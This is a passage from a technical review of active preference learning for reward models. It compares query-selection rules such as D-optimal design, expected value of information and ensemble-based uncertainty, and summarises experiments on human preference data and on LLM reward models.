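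Noise also makes the weights easier to learn in some ways. A person who never errs reveals only which outcome is better. If a person's choices instead follow the Bradley-Terry model, how often they choose each outcome also shows how much better one is than the other. Noisy answers can therefore sometimes identify weights that noiseless answers to the same questions would leave undetermined.

### The constant factor

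Selection can still reduce the constant. A system that knows the weights fairly well can choose near-ties, for which p(1 − p) is 0.25. The saving is the ratio of 0.25 to the average p(1 − p) for random pairs, which is lower. The table gives this ratio for pairs that vary equally in all directions and have bell-shaped reward differences.

| Typical reward difference s | How often the person picks the better of two random outcomes | Saving from choosing near-ties |
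|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 1.2 times |
| 3 | 84% | 2.2 times |
| 10 | 95% | 6.4 times |

The saving does not depend on the dimension d. It increases as the person answers more reliably, and it has no limit for someone who never errs, as in bisection.

Choosing pairs that differ more can also help, because doubling every feature difference makes a near-tie four times as informative. But if the features vary independently, such pairs are harder to find in high dimensions, because the overall difference between two outcomes varies from pair to pair by about 22 percent with ten features and only 2 percent with 1,000.

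Selection saves much more when random pairs cover the directions unevenly. If an attribute differs in only one pair out of a thousand, a system that asks only about those pairs can learn the attribute's weight with about a thousandth of the questions that random selection would need. The saving comes from shifting questions from well-covered directions to poorly covered ones, and it can be large in any number of dimensions.

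### Concentrating on undecided pairs

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, argue that D- and G-optimal design choose the wrong pairs to ask about. Zhao and Jun want to predict which response a person prefers in every pair of a fixed pool, so only the sign of the reward difference matters. If the estimated difference is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.1 ± 0.5 for another, the sign is clear for the first pair but not for the second, even though the second interval is much narrower. G-optimal design would ask about the first pair because it uses only the width of the interval.

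Zhao and Jun instead subtract the size of the estimated difference from the half-width of the interval and ask about the pair with the highest score. Here the scores are −1 and 0.4, so their rule chooses the second pair. Information gain also somewhat favors near-ties, through the factor p(1 − p), but it would still choose the first pair here because that answer reveals more about the weights, even though it is unlikely to change a prediction.

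To show how much this can matter, Zhao and Jun construct a case with d pairs, each of which tests one weight. The last weight is a small number ε and the rest are 1. Finding the sign of the last weight takes about 1/ε² answers. The G-optimal rule spreads its questions almost evenly, so it asks about each pair roughly 1/ε² times and needs about d/ε² answers in total. Random selection would need about as many, because it also spreads its questions evenly. Zhao and Jun's rule stops asking about the easy pairs early and needs about d + 1/ε² answers.

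They also prove a lower bound for any method that gets every sign right with probability 1 − δ. The answers must provide enough evidence to rule out each alternative reward function that would reverse at least one preference. The expected evidence from one answer is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predictions of the true reward function and those of the alternative. In the example with 100 weights, ε = 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, the bound is about 1,700 answers for the small weight and 19 for each of the others, or about 3,600 in total. Spreading the answers evenly across the weights would take at least 170,000.

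The factor of almost 50 depends on having one hard pair among many easy ones. If all 100 weights were 0.1, every method would need at least 170,000 answers. If half the weights were 0.1, moving answers away from the easy half could at most halve the number of answers needed. The person also cares least about the outcome on the hard pairs. With a reward difference of 0.1, the person picks the better response only 52 percent of the time.

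The guarantee has very large constants and applies to a more elaborate algorithm than the simple rule. That algorithm starts with a warm-up whose length grows roughly as d². For 1,000 dimensions, the formula gives more than a billion answers.

#### Tests on preference data

Zhao and Jun tested the simple rule on Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" dataset, which contains human comparisons of chatbot responses. They used Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, to turn the text into features and trained only a linear reward on those features. They selected 50 pairs at a time and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data. Choosing pairs by this rule led to more accurate predictions of held-out preferences than random selection, uncertainty sampling, D-optimal design and two other methods. D-optimal design did well early but then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling started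 slowly and nearly caught up. On Nectar, another preference dataset, the rule was clearly ahead only early on, and uncertainty sampling later matched it.

In a second test, the reward model chose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models rated the choices. By both models' ratings, the new rule did better on average than all five alternatives at each of three budgets. Some of the confidence intervals included zero, and the advantage over D-optimal design was among the smaller. Because the ratings came from models, the test does not show whether people would notice the improvement.

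A synthetic test of the more elaborate algorithm gives a better idea of how many answers precision requires. The test used 100 pairs in only 15 dimensions, with reward differences below 0.1 for 40 of the pairs, and replaced the long warm-up with 75 answers. Zhao and Jun compared the methods after 10,048 and 20,000 answers by counting the pairs whose sign each method could determine confidently. Their method had the highest count both times. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the others because the hard pairs all shared one direction and nearly all of its queries were about that direction.

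### Ten, a thousand and a million dimensions

The formula for noisy answers gives rough totals for systems of different sizes. These totals assume a person who picks the better of two random outcomes 84 percent of the time (s = 3) and a target error of 0.1 radians. The counting bound in the table's second column uses the same target error.

| Dimensions | Noiseless, at least | Noisy, chosen pairs | Noisy, random pairs |
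|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 440 | 970 |
| 1,000 | 3,300 | 44,000 | 97,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.3 million | 44 million | 97 million |

With ten dimensions, one person can answer enough questions whether they are selected or random. At the pace of the backflip experiment, selection would shorten the work from about an hour to half an hour. With 1,000 dimensions, no individual will answer 44,000 questions, but a company could collect that many answers from a large group if its members shared one reward function. Wang and colleagues collected almost that many, so halving the number of questions could make such a project affordable. With a million equally uncertain dimensions, neither random nor selected questions are feasible, because a realistic budget would run out while answers to random questions were still almost as informative as answers to selected ones.

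A good prior reduces these totals by lowering the effective dimension. With only 100 directions still uncertain, the total falls to about 4,400 chosen answers, or 9,700 random ones if the random pairs differ mainly in those directions.

Selection can cut the number of questions by more than half when random pairs differ mostly in features whose weights the system already knows. Suppose a reward function has 1,000 independent features and the prior settles all but ten of the weights. On average, only 1 percent of a random pair's squared difference lies along those ten features. If the system searches 500,000 fresh random pairs for each question, it can find a near-tie with about 4 percent of its squared difference along them. The larger share and the near-tie together make the answer roughly eight times as informative as a random one, so about 120 chosen answers could replace 970 random ones.

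The system could save even more comparisons by constructing pairs that differ only in the ten uncertain features, but with text it may be limited to the pairs it can find. The savings also depend on correctly identifying which ten features are still uncertain. If the posterior is concentrated on a wrong value for a weight, selection will avoid the comparisons that could correct it, whereas random pairs will continue to test every feature that varies among them.

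## Learning only what the decision needs

Many reward functions lead to the same choice, so a system can learn a lot about a person without choosing any better for them. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, points out that an optimal decision usually doesn't require full knowledge of someone's preferences, because some outcomes cannot happen in a given situation and others barely affect how good the decision is. A system that knows which decision it has to make can score questions by how much they help with that decision instead of by how many bits they reveal.

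### An informative question that changes nothing

Suppose a booking service has to choose a place for a customer's dinner. An Italian restaurant has a reward of 6. A seafood restaurant has a reward of 10 if the customer likes seafood, which is 80 percent likely, and 0 otherwise. Of two cafés, one has a reward of 5 and the other 0, but the service has no idea which is which. For simplicity, the customer answers without error.

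| Question | Information gain (bits) | Expected reward of the booking |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8 |
| Which café do you prefer? | 1 | 8 |
| Seafood or Italian? | 0.72 | 9.2 |

If the service asks nothing, it books the seafood restaurant, which has an expected reward of 8. Asking about the cafés gives a full bit of information but doesn't change the booking, because even the better café is worse than the Italian restaurant. Asking about the restaurants gives less information but settles the decision. The customer then gets a reward of 10 with probability 0.8 and 6 with probability 0.2, or 9.2 on average, and the service never needs to find out about the cafés.

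### Expected value of information

The expected value of information (EVOI) of a question is the improvement in expected reward from being able to choose after hearing the answer:

EVOI(q) = Σₐ P(a) maxₓ E[r(x) | a] − maxₓ E[r(x)].

Here a ranges over the possible answers and x over the available options. The restaurant question has an EVOI of 9.2 − 8 = 1.2, and the café question has an EVOI of zero.

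Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, used this score to help women decide about prenatal tests for Down's syndrome, which carry a risk of miscarriage. Doctors at the time routinely recommended testing to every woman over 35. The researchers found that the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. The decision had more than 70 possible outcomes, too many to ask about each one in detail.

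Their questions offer a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble that gives the best possible outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Someone who prefers the certain outcome gives it a reward above p, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. Chajewska and colleagues show that, if the rewards of different outcomes are independent, the most valuable p is always a point where the best strategy changes. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the best strategy changes at 0.9. Maximizing information gain would mean asking at p = 0.5, which gives 1 bit. But the expected reward would then be 0.25 or 0.75, both below 0.9, so the answer wouldn't affect the strategy. Asking at p = 0.9 gives only 0.47 bits but determines which strategy is better.

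EVOI also makes it easier to decide when to stop asking questions. It has the same units as the reward, so a designer who can express the burden of a question in those units can compare the two directly, without deciding how much reward a bit of information is worth. Chajewska and colleagues use a related rule, stopping when the expected loss from acting on the current recommendation rather than on full knowledge of the person's preferences falls below a threshold.

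#### When one answer is not enough

Like the stopping rule for information gain, one-step EVOI can end the questioning too early. Boutilier notes that if no single answer can change the decision, every question has an EVOI of zero. In *Active Collaborative Filtering*, a paper on product recommendation, Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin (2003) make the same point about pairs of questions that are valuable only when both are asked.

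Suppose the restaurant customer gives the right answer only 70 percent of the time. The service should switch to the Italian restaurant if the probability that the customer dislikes seafood exceeds 40 percent. One answer in favour of Italian raises that probability from 20 to only 37 percent, so asking once has no value. A second such answer, with an independent chance of error, would raise it to 58 percent. Asking twice is therefore worth 0.3, but a rule that looks only one question ahead would never ask the first question. A rule based on information gain would ask it, because even the first answer gives 0.08 bits.

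Boutilier's solution is to treat the whole conversation as a single decision problem. At each point the system either makes its final choice or asks another question at a cost c(q). Leaving out a discount factor for later rewards, the value of holding beliefs P is

V(P) = max { maxₓ E[r(x)], max_q [Σₐ P(a) V(Pₐ) − c(q)] },

where Pₐ stands for the beliefs after answer a. Since V(Pₐ) includes the value of any later questions, the system can see that it is worth asking twice. An exact solution is out of reach when rewards are continuous, so Boutilier trains an approximation in advance.

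One-step EVOI is itself expensive to maximise over all possible questions. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, found a shortcut for questions that ask people to pick their favourite from a set S. If people answer without error, the best set to ask about is also the best set to recommend, meaning the one with the highest expected reward for its favourite member:

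E[max over x in S of r(x)].

The two restaurants score 9.2 and the two cafés 5. Two identical seafood restaurants score only 8, so this rule doesn't favor identical options as volume removal does. The score is also submodular, and *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) uses this property to build sets greedily, which guarantees at least 63 percent of the best possible score.

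### Information about the best policy

A robot has to choose a policy, a rule for acting in every situation, and there are usually far too many policies to list. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food for someone and has time for only four moves. Only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot only has to ask for ratings of the apple and the corn. A method that tried to learn the whole reward function would ask about all four foods.

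One could choose questions by their information about which policy is best. However, keeping track of a probability for every policy is infeasible, and it does not matter which of two policies is better if they are almost equally good. Lindner and colleagues instead draw reward functions from the posterior and find a good policy for each. Let G(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect to collect. The system picks the two candidates π₁ and π₂ for which the difference in G is most uncertain, then asks the question that maximises

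I(G(π₁) − G(π₂); answer).

They tested this on two simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A program with the true reward function rated short clips of movement. After 20 ratings, the targeted method gave the first robot a policy that earned 2.4 points less than the best policy, compared with 13.3 less for plain information gain and 11.8 less for random selection. For the second robot, the gaps were 2.2, 17.2 and 15. Plain information gain selected questions about parts of the corridor that did not matter for improving the current policy. The targeted method found better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward function overall.

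The results with comparisons were less impressive. In a driving simulation with a linear reward, the targeted method had a small advantage over plain information gain. With neural networks and 1,400 comparisons on each of eight control tasks, it learned faster on average but did worse than random selection on a few tasks. It also needs much more computation because it has to keep training candidate policies. The corridor experiments took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the other methods.

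### Reward functions that behave alike

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer say which differences between reward functions matter. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that is high when the reward functions with weights w and w′ behave alike. The system then chooses the question with the highest

Σₐ P(a) E[f(w, w′) | a],

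where w and w′ are two independent draws from the posterior after answer a. Once all the remaining reward functions behave alike, more questions cannot improve the score, even if the weights are still uncertain.

In the restaurant example, let f be 1 if two reward functions lead to the same booking and 0 otherwise. After the café question, two draws agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. After the restaurant question, they always agree, so the score is 1. Ellis and colleagues also show that plain information gain is a special case, with f equal to the logarithm of the posterior probability of w.

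The system can calculate the score by reweighting one set of reward functions sampled from the current posterior, so it doesn't need to draw a new set for every possible answer. But with M sampled reward functions, it has to sum over M² pairs for each question, whereas plain information gain needs only M terms.

### Comparing treatments for Parkinson's disease

*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a medical decision. Levodopa and dopamine agonists are standard first treatments for Parkinson's disease, but they affect symptoms and side effects differently. A clinician compares pairs of outcome profiles, each with scores for 13 symptoms and complications. The researchers want to know Ψ(x), the probability that a clinician would prefer the outcome under agonists to the outcome under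 levodopa for patients with characteristics x. They choose the comparison with the highest average of I(Ψ(x); answer) over the patients they want to treat.

The paper gives an example of how this differs from learning the reward function. Suppose a treatment improves mobility for everyone, but relieves pain for half the patients and worsens it by the same amount for the other half. Asking about pain relief alone reveals one of the clinician's weights and helps predict the preferred outcome in each half. But the effects on pain cancel in the average, so the answer gives no information about Ψ.

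The experiments used a simulated clinician and a simulated cohort based on real patient data, and varied how much the treatments differed. The table gives the typical error in Ψ after 80 comparisons, calculated as the square root of the reported mean squared error. The first 20 comparisons were random for every method.

| Target of the questions | Tiny difference | Mild difference | Strong difference |
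|---|---|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 5.4 points | 10.3 points | 15.6 points |
| Reward function | 3.6 points | 9.3 points | 13.5 points |
| Individual treatment comparisons | 3.3 points | 7.3 points | 8.1 points |
| Treatment effect Ψ | 3.6 points | 4.9 points | 3.6 points |

When the treatments differed mildly, targeting Ψ gave a lower error after 80 comparisons than plain information gain did after 120. When they hardly differed, targeting Ψ had no advantage. The simulated clinician made random errors of exactly the kind the model assumed, so we don't know how much of the improvement would remain with real clinicians, who also disagree with each other.

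### How targeting lowers the effective dimension

With a linear reward function and K options, the best choice depends on the weights only through the K − 1 reward differences

w·(φ(xᵢ) − φ(x₁)), for i = 2, …, K.

With ten options, at most nine directions affect the choice, even if there are a million weights. Identifying the best of the ten takes at most log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits, whereas finding the reward direction in 1,000 dimensions to within 0.1 radians takes 3,300 bits. The answers may be noisy if the best options are nearly tied, but then a wrong choice loses little reward.

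The saving shrinks as the range of decisions grows. A chatbot, for example, has to choose between responses to any prompt a user might send, and the differences between those responses may together span every dimension of the reward function. Targeting can still help by giving less priority to weights that affect few decisions, but it can't ignore most of the weights.

### Transfer to new decisions

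Targeting may leave the learned reward function unreliable for decisions nobody planned for, which is the main argument for learning the whole function. If both restaurants close, a service that asked only about them has to pick a café at random, for an expected reward of 2.5. A service using plain information gain would have asked about the cafés first, and the customer would get 5. Lindner and colleagues accept that their method might not be best for learning a reward function that generalises, because they designed it for one environment. They suggest targeting a range of environments instead.

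That would work for situations the designer can assign a probability to. If both restaurants are closed one evening in 20, the question about the cafés is worth 0.05 × 2.5 = 0.125, and the service should ask it if the burden of asking is less than that. It would not work for situations the designer leaves out.

Ellis and colleagues tested transfer in three experiments. In a simulation of a robot that feeds a patient, the system asked about the movements of one model of arm, and they then tested the learned reward function on another. In a language experiment, the system asked about Reddit comments on veterinary questions and was tested on comments about philosophy. The comments were real, but the preferences came from 50 randomly generated sets of weights on features such as readability and sentiment. The third experiment used synthetic data with 15 features. In all three, the targeted methods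 transferred better than plain information gain, by up to 85 percent according to the paper.

These results suggest that learning about every weight is not always the best preparation for a new setting. But the targeted methods had examples from the new setting when they chose their questions, so the experiments provide little evidence about settings that nobody foresaw. The synthetic test was also mild, because every feature had nearly the same mean and variance in both settings. Part of the targeted methods' advantage in that test may have come from choosing questions with the same measures that the researchers later used for evaluation.

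Giordani and colleagues provide some evidence that targeting need not make the reward function worse in general. They tested the learned reward functions on 2,000 comparisons from the general pool. Reward functions learned from 80 or more targeted comparisons were at least as accurate as those learned using plain information gain, and at most one percentage point more accurate. But average accuracy can hide errors in particular cases, and the researchers warn that the result may be less accurate for groups that are rare among the target patients.

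A more decisive experiment would target one decision, use the learned reward function for an unrelated one, and compare the result with plain information gain after the same number of answers. None of these three studies did this. The argument for learning the whole reward function is probably strongest when the system can ask enough questions to come close, which is realistic for ten dimensions but not for thousands. With fewer questions, plain information gain also leaves much of the reward function uncertain, including parts that matter for the decision at hand. A targeted system with a good posterior can at least detect that it has learned nothing about the cafés, and ask about them if the restaurants close and the customer is still available to answer.

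## Estimating uncertainty in language-model reward models

Every score described so far relies on the posterior, which in practice is a sample of reward functions. If all the functions in the sample share a mistake, the score will not reveal it. Suppose four reward models predict that a person will choose response A with probabilities of 0.88, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.91, but the person would actually choose B nine times out of ten. The estimated information gain is about 0.001 bits, so the system will not ask the question that would correct all four models. The estimate can also be too high. Random differences in training may make reward models disagree about pairs that earlier answers already settle, and the system then wastes questions on those pairs.

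*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) notes that computing the posterior and sampling from it are intractable for nearly all reward models the size of a language model. The usual substitute is an ensemble. Networks trained from scratch start from different random weights, so they tend to differ where the preference data does not constrain them. Reward models for language instead start as copies of the same pretrained network that differ only in a new output layer. On a pair unlike any in the training data, they all rely on what they learned in pretraining, so they agree just as closely when pretraining is wrong about the pair as when it is right.

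### An early negative result

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether an ensemble could reduce the number of human comparisons needed to judge summaries of Reddit posts. They estimated that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take one person more than four years of full-time work.

Each reward model began as a copy of a language model with 417 million parameters. Gleave and Irving gave each copy a new random output layer and a random half of the comparisons, then trained the whole network. People had already labelled all the pairs, so choosing a pair simply meant revealing its label. For each of 4,096 labels, the system drew 16 pairs at random and picked one of them by one of four rules:

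- Random selection took any of the 16.
- Uncertainty sampling took the pair whose answer was hardest to predict.
- Thompson sampling picked one reward model at random and took the pair to which it gave the highest reward.
- The variance rule took the pair on which the predicted probabilities varied most, as in the backflip system.

None of the three active rules led to significantly better predictions of held-out human choices than random selection did. The result was the same with 1,024 labels and on a separate test set of news summaries.

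The fault could have been in the uncertainty estimates, the rules that used them, or the pairs themselves, which might all have been about equally informative. To find out, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labelers with a reward model trained on all the data, so that they knew exactly how noisy each answer was. They then checked whether the ensemble disagreed most on the pairs where its predictions were furthest from the truth. The rank correlation between disagreement and error rose from 0.25 with three reward models to at most 0.36 with 42. Even the higher figure explains only about 13 percent of the variation in error. The ensemble's average probabilities were fairly well calibrated, so the difficulty was separating model uncertainty from answer noise.

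A rough calculation shows how much such a weak correlation limits selection. If the errors follow a bell curve, the largest of 16 is on average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. If a system instead picks one of the 16 pairs using a score that has a correlation of 0.36 with the error, the chosen pair's error is on average only about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the reward models were too similar because they all came from one pretrained network. They conjecture that a reward model has to stay close to the pretrained network to learn from few labels, but that if all members of an ensemble stay close, their predictions will differ too little to measure uncertainty. They suggest pretraining several smaller language models instead, but did not try this, so the explanation is untested.

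They also suggest that ensembles of thousands of reward models might be good enough, since the correlation rose with ensemble size. This seems optimistic. A larger ensemble measures disagreement more precisely, but the typical sampling error of the variance is already down to 22 percent with 42 members, and adding more does not remove the mistakes that all members inherit.

The experiment may also understate how much selection can help. The system could choose only among existing pairs, and Gleave and Irving point out that newly generated pairs might have been more informative. A reward model of this size also agreed with only 62 percent of the human labels even after training on all 92,858 comparisons, so better selection could have added a few percentage points at most.

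### Freezing the language model

Later work often reduces computation by freezing the pretrained language model, using it to turn each text into a list of features, and keeping all the uncertainty in small networks that compute a reward from those features. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) adds a term to the information gain to keep batches varied. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applies optimal design to the last layer of a small network. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) uses small networks whose training preserves some of their initial random differences.

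| | What is uncertain | Frozen language model | Who answers | Pairs to choose from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues | An ensemble of small networks | 7 to 140 billion parameters | People | About 92,000 existing pairs |
| Shen and colleagues | The last layer of one small network | 2 to 8 billion parameters | Reward models | 20,000 new pairs per round |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Ten small networks | Gemini Nano | A reward model | 4,950 new pairs per prompt |

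### Adding variety to the score

Melo and colleagues used the same Reddit comparisons as Gleave and Irving, but they blame redundant pairs as well as poor uncertainty estimates. They chose 320 pairs at a time, and a batch of the highest-scoring pairs tends to contain near-copies, as it did in robotics. Their pool contained several pairs for each of about 14,000 posts. When they ranked pairs by information gain alone, only about 70 percent of the posts in a batch were distinct, and some posts appeared more than ten times in the first batch.

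Their method, BAL-PM, scores a pair by its information gain plus a small multiple β of an entropy term. The entropy measures how widely the chosen prompts (here, the posts) are spread over the language model's feature space. In the version that worked best, the term for prompt x is

e(x) = log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1).

D(x) is twice the distance from x to its 13th-nearest neighbour among all the prompts, so prompts in sparse regions score higher. n(x) is the number of prompts within that neighbour's distance of x that the system has already chosen. The digamma function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm and satisfies ψ(n + 1) = ψ(n) + 1/n, so the first nearby choice lowers e(x) by 1, the second by 1/2 and the third by 1/3. Melo and colleagues set β to 0.01, so the first nearby choice lowers a pair's score as much as losing 0.01 nats of information gain would.

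While building a batch, the system keeps the information gains fixed and updates only the counts n(x), which takes very little computation. The language model runs only once, at the start, to compute the features. On a single GPU, this took a few hours for the 7-billion-parameter model and about four days for the larger ones. Each experiment then took about a day.

BAL-PM needed 33 percent fewer labels than random selection to predict preferences equally well on Reddit posts, and 68 percent fewer on news summaries, which were not in its training pool. With 24,000 labels, its predictions on Reddit were about as good as those of a reward model trained on the full dataset. Information gain alone was no better than random selection on Reddit, even with the largest language models, although it helped on the news summaries.

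The information gain still contributed, because the entropy term alone also did worse than the combination. Replacing the information gain with the total unpredictability of the answer hurt performance too. The disagreement between the small networks was therefore useful, at least when another term kept the batches varied.

Redundancy probably explains less of Gleave and Irving's result, because their system took only one pair from each random draw of 16 and so was unlikely to select many pairs about the same post together. The size of BAL-PM's advantage also depends on the pool having several pairs per prompt, since a developer who uses a new prompt for every query has fewer near-duplicates to avoid.

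The reported savings leave out 33,083 human comparisons that Melo and colleagues used to decide when to stop training and to tune the method. Random selection also used these comparisons to decide when to stop, and results changed little when β was ten times larger or smaller, so the comparison between the methods seems reasonably fair. But a project trying to save labels may not have 33,000 to spare for validation. Melo and colleagues also warn that the entropy term may favour nonsensical prompts if the language model scatters them across its feature space.

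### Fisher information on the last layer

Shen and colleagues use a single small network with three hidden layers as the reward model, with the language model's features as input. They treat the output of the last hidden layer as the features φ of a linear reward function and apply D-optimal design to the final weights, the only weights they consider uncertain. They retrain the hidden layers after every batch, but assume these layers are correct when choosing pairs.

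The method takes little compute because it calculates uncertainty with a formula instead of training an ensemble. Retraining the network on 10,000 comparisons takes a few minutes, much less time than people take to make the comparisons.

Rather than search for the batch with the largest determinant, Shen and colleagues start with all 20,000 candidate pairs and calculate how strongly the determinant depends on each one. Let v be the difference in last-layer features between a pair's two responses, p the predicted probability of choosing the first, and M the sum of p(1 − p)vvᵀ over all the candidates. Differentiating the determinant gives each pair a score proportional to

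p(1 − p) vᵀM⁻¹v.

The score is high for near-ties that differ in directions few other candidates cover. It does not depend on which other pairs are in the batch, so a system that takes the highest scores will choose both copies of a duplicated good pair. Choosing the batch by its determinant would favor replacing the second copy with a different pair. Shen and colleagues also describe a version that draws pairs at random in proportion to their scores, which makes such repeats less likely.

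One study compared eight ways of choosing pairs, including random selection, on prompts from Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" dataset. With the same number of labels, reward models trained on pairs chosen by D-optimal design ranked new responses more accurately than those trained using the other methods, and their results varied less between runs. A version of D-optimal design that took account of earlier answers did similarly well. Both versions worked better with small batches, down to 125 pairs. Both also beat BatchBALD, which estimates the information gain of a whole batch from a Bayesian neural network.

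Existing reward models supplied all the answers, which may have favoured the method. Shen and colleagues think last-layer selection works because rewards are already close to linear in a language model's features. That is more likely to hold for a reward model's answers than for a person's, because the reward model computes its answers from similar features. D-optimal design did less well when Zhao and Jun tested it on human comparisons from the same dataset.

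#### Comparing answers to different prompts

Annotators usually compare two responses to the same prompt, but the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the two responses' rewards, so Shen and colleagues also allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts. With 500 prompts and ten responses to each, there are 22,500 pairs within prompts but more than 12 million pairs overall. With every selection method, the reward model learned more from the same number of labels when pairs could come from the larger set, and uncertainty sampling improved most.

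It is unclear whether people could compare responses to different prompts, for example by judging whether a good recipe is better than a good letter of condolence. Ordinary comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't help, because adding a constant c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x does not change the preference probabilities between them. A reward model trained only on ordinary comparisons therefore has an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which partly determines how it ranks responses across prompts. People's answers might instead reflect which prompt seemed more important. The advantage of comparing across prompts needs to be tested with human annotators before anyone relies on it.

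### Small networks that stay different

An epistemic neural network takes an extra input z, which selects one of many reward functions r(x, y | z) for prompt x and response y. Drawing z at random is meant to work like drawing a reward function from the posterior. In the version that Dwaracherla and colleagues tested, z picks one of ten small networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 units. The networks share the frozen features of Gemini Nano, a small language model from Google.

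Each network starts from its own random weights, and training penalises it for moving away from them. Training on many relevant answers brings the networks into agreement, but where there are few, they keep more of their initial differences and continue to disagree. This directly addresses the lack of diversity that Gleave and Irving suspected, but the initial differences are random rather than based on knowledge of how people's preferences are likely to vary.

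A later system, described in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), preserves the differences another way, by pairing each of its 100 small networks with a random network that is never trained. Together, these networks add less than 5 percent to the size of a nine-billion-parameter reward model.

#### Checking the uncertainty estimates

Dwaracherla and colleagues also checked whether the differences between networks were informative, by testing predictions of several answers at once. Predicting one result at a time can't distinguish a fair coin from one drawn at random from a bag of two, where one lands heads 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. Either way, the first toss has a 50 percent chance of heads. But two tosses of the drawn coin both land heads with probability 0.41, compared with 0.25 for a fair coin. A forecaster who treats the drawn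 coin as fair needs 2 bits to describe the two results, while one who knows about the two coins needs 1.68 on average.

After 40,000 comparisons, the epistemic network and an ordinary reward model predicted single answers about equally well. The epistemic network was much better at predicting answers jointly, so its disagreements contained information about what it had not yet learned. Dwaracherla and colleagues call this a sanity check. Unlike Gleave and Irving's test, it does not measure whether the networks disagree most about the right pairs.

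#### Information gain and the best response

To compare selection rules, Dwaracherla and colleagues used Gemini Nano to generate 100 responses to each prompt. A larger reward model, based on Gemini Pro, simulated the annotator. Its choices were noisy. If it compared the same two responses twice, it would make the same choice about 62 percent of the time, as would a person who picks the better response about 75 percent of the time.

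The infomax rule chose the pair with the greatest variance in predicted probability. Double Thompson sampling drew two of the ten networks at random and paired the response that each scored highest. Each learned reward model then picked the best of 100 responses to new prompts, and the simulated annotator compared that response with an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Double Thompson sampling needed only about a tenth as many queries to match what random selection achieved with 30,000. It also did much better than the best rule that used predicted rewards without estimating uncertainty. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax kept collecting information about responses that were already clearly bad, which methods that target the decision are meant to avoid.

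The small networks may not fully explain the contrast with Gleave and Irving's result. The system chose from 4,950 new pairs for each prompt, compared with 16 existing pairs per label in the earlier experiment. The measure of success was also different, because choosing a good response does not require predicting every comparison. Training the small networks takes little compute, but generating 100 responses per query takes a lot. At 40,000 queries, Gemini Nano generated four million responses.

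### What frozen features leave out

Keeping uncertainty only in the final layers assumes that the features below them are adequate. With a linear reward on features φ, the uncertainty in the reward difference Δ between two responses is

Var(Δ) = vᵀΣv,

where v = φ(A) − φ(B) and Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights. If the two responses have identical features, v is zero and so is the variance, however uncertain the weights are. Replacing the linear layer with small networks does not help, because each of them gives the same reward to two identical inputs.

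Suppose two drafts of an email differ only in that one gives away a colleague's secret, and the features do not capture this difference. Every reward model in the sample predicts a tie, so the estimated information gain is zero and the system does not select the pair for comparison. If a person compares them anyway and strongly prefers the discreet draft, the system can only treat the answer as noise.

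A large language model probably represents most differences between texts at least faintly, so faint features may be a more common problem than missing ones. If one feature varies a tenth as much as another and the prior treats their weights alike, it contributes a hundredth as much to Var(Δ). When little uncertainty remains, comparisons that test the fainter feature also appear to be worth about a hundredth as much. How much a feature varies depends on training to predict text, not on how much people care about it. Shen and colleagues likewise ask whether features that capture human values differ fundamentally from those that are best for generating text. BAL-PM's entropy term does not solve this problem, because it measures variety in the same feature space.

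With frozen features, the reward model cannot learn anything the features leave out, whichever selection rule is used. Training the lower layers on the comparisons could create a missing feature, but only if the selected pairs include some that depend on it. Random selection includes such pairs as often as they occur in the pool, while selection by information gain avoids them.

Asghari and colleagues train the lower layers through a separate main output and treat them as fixed only when updating the 100 uncertainty networks. The features can then improve, but all 100 networks share them, so disagreement between the networks still does not show where the features may be wrong. Asghari and colleagues list modelling uncertainty deeper in the network as future work.

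Letting more of a reward model's layers vary may not be enough to estimate its uncertainty well. Gleave and Irving trained every layer of every reward model in their ensemble, and the ensemble's disagreement still predicted its errors poorly. PreferenceEKF lets every weight of a network change, but Zhou and Biyik tested it only on small networks. Experiments with simulated annotators may also fail to show when a reward model cannot represent something that annotators care about. Gemini Pro and Gemini Nano probably compute many of the same features, so the preferences of an annotator simulated with one will seldom depend on something that the other cannot represent.

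## Does selection beat random choice in language-model training?

Most of the tests described so far measured how well a reward model predicts answers. Developers ultimately want a better language model, and a more accurate reward model does not guarantee one. Four studies from 2026 measured how selection affected the trained language model, and their results seem to conflict.

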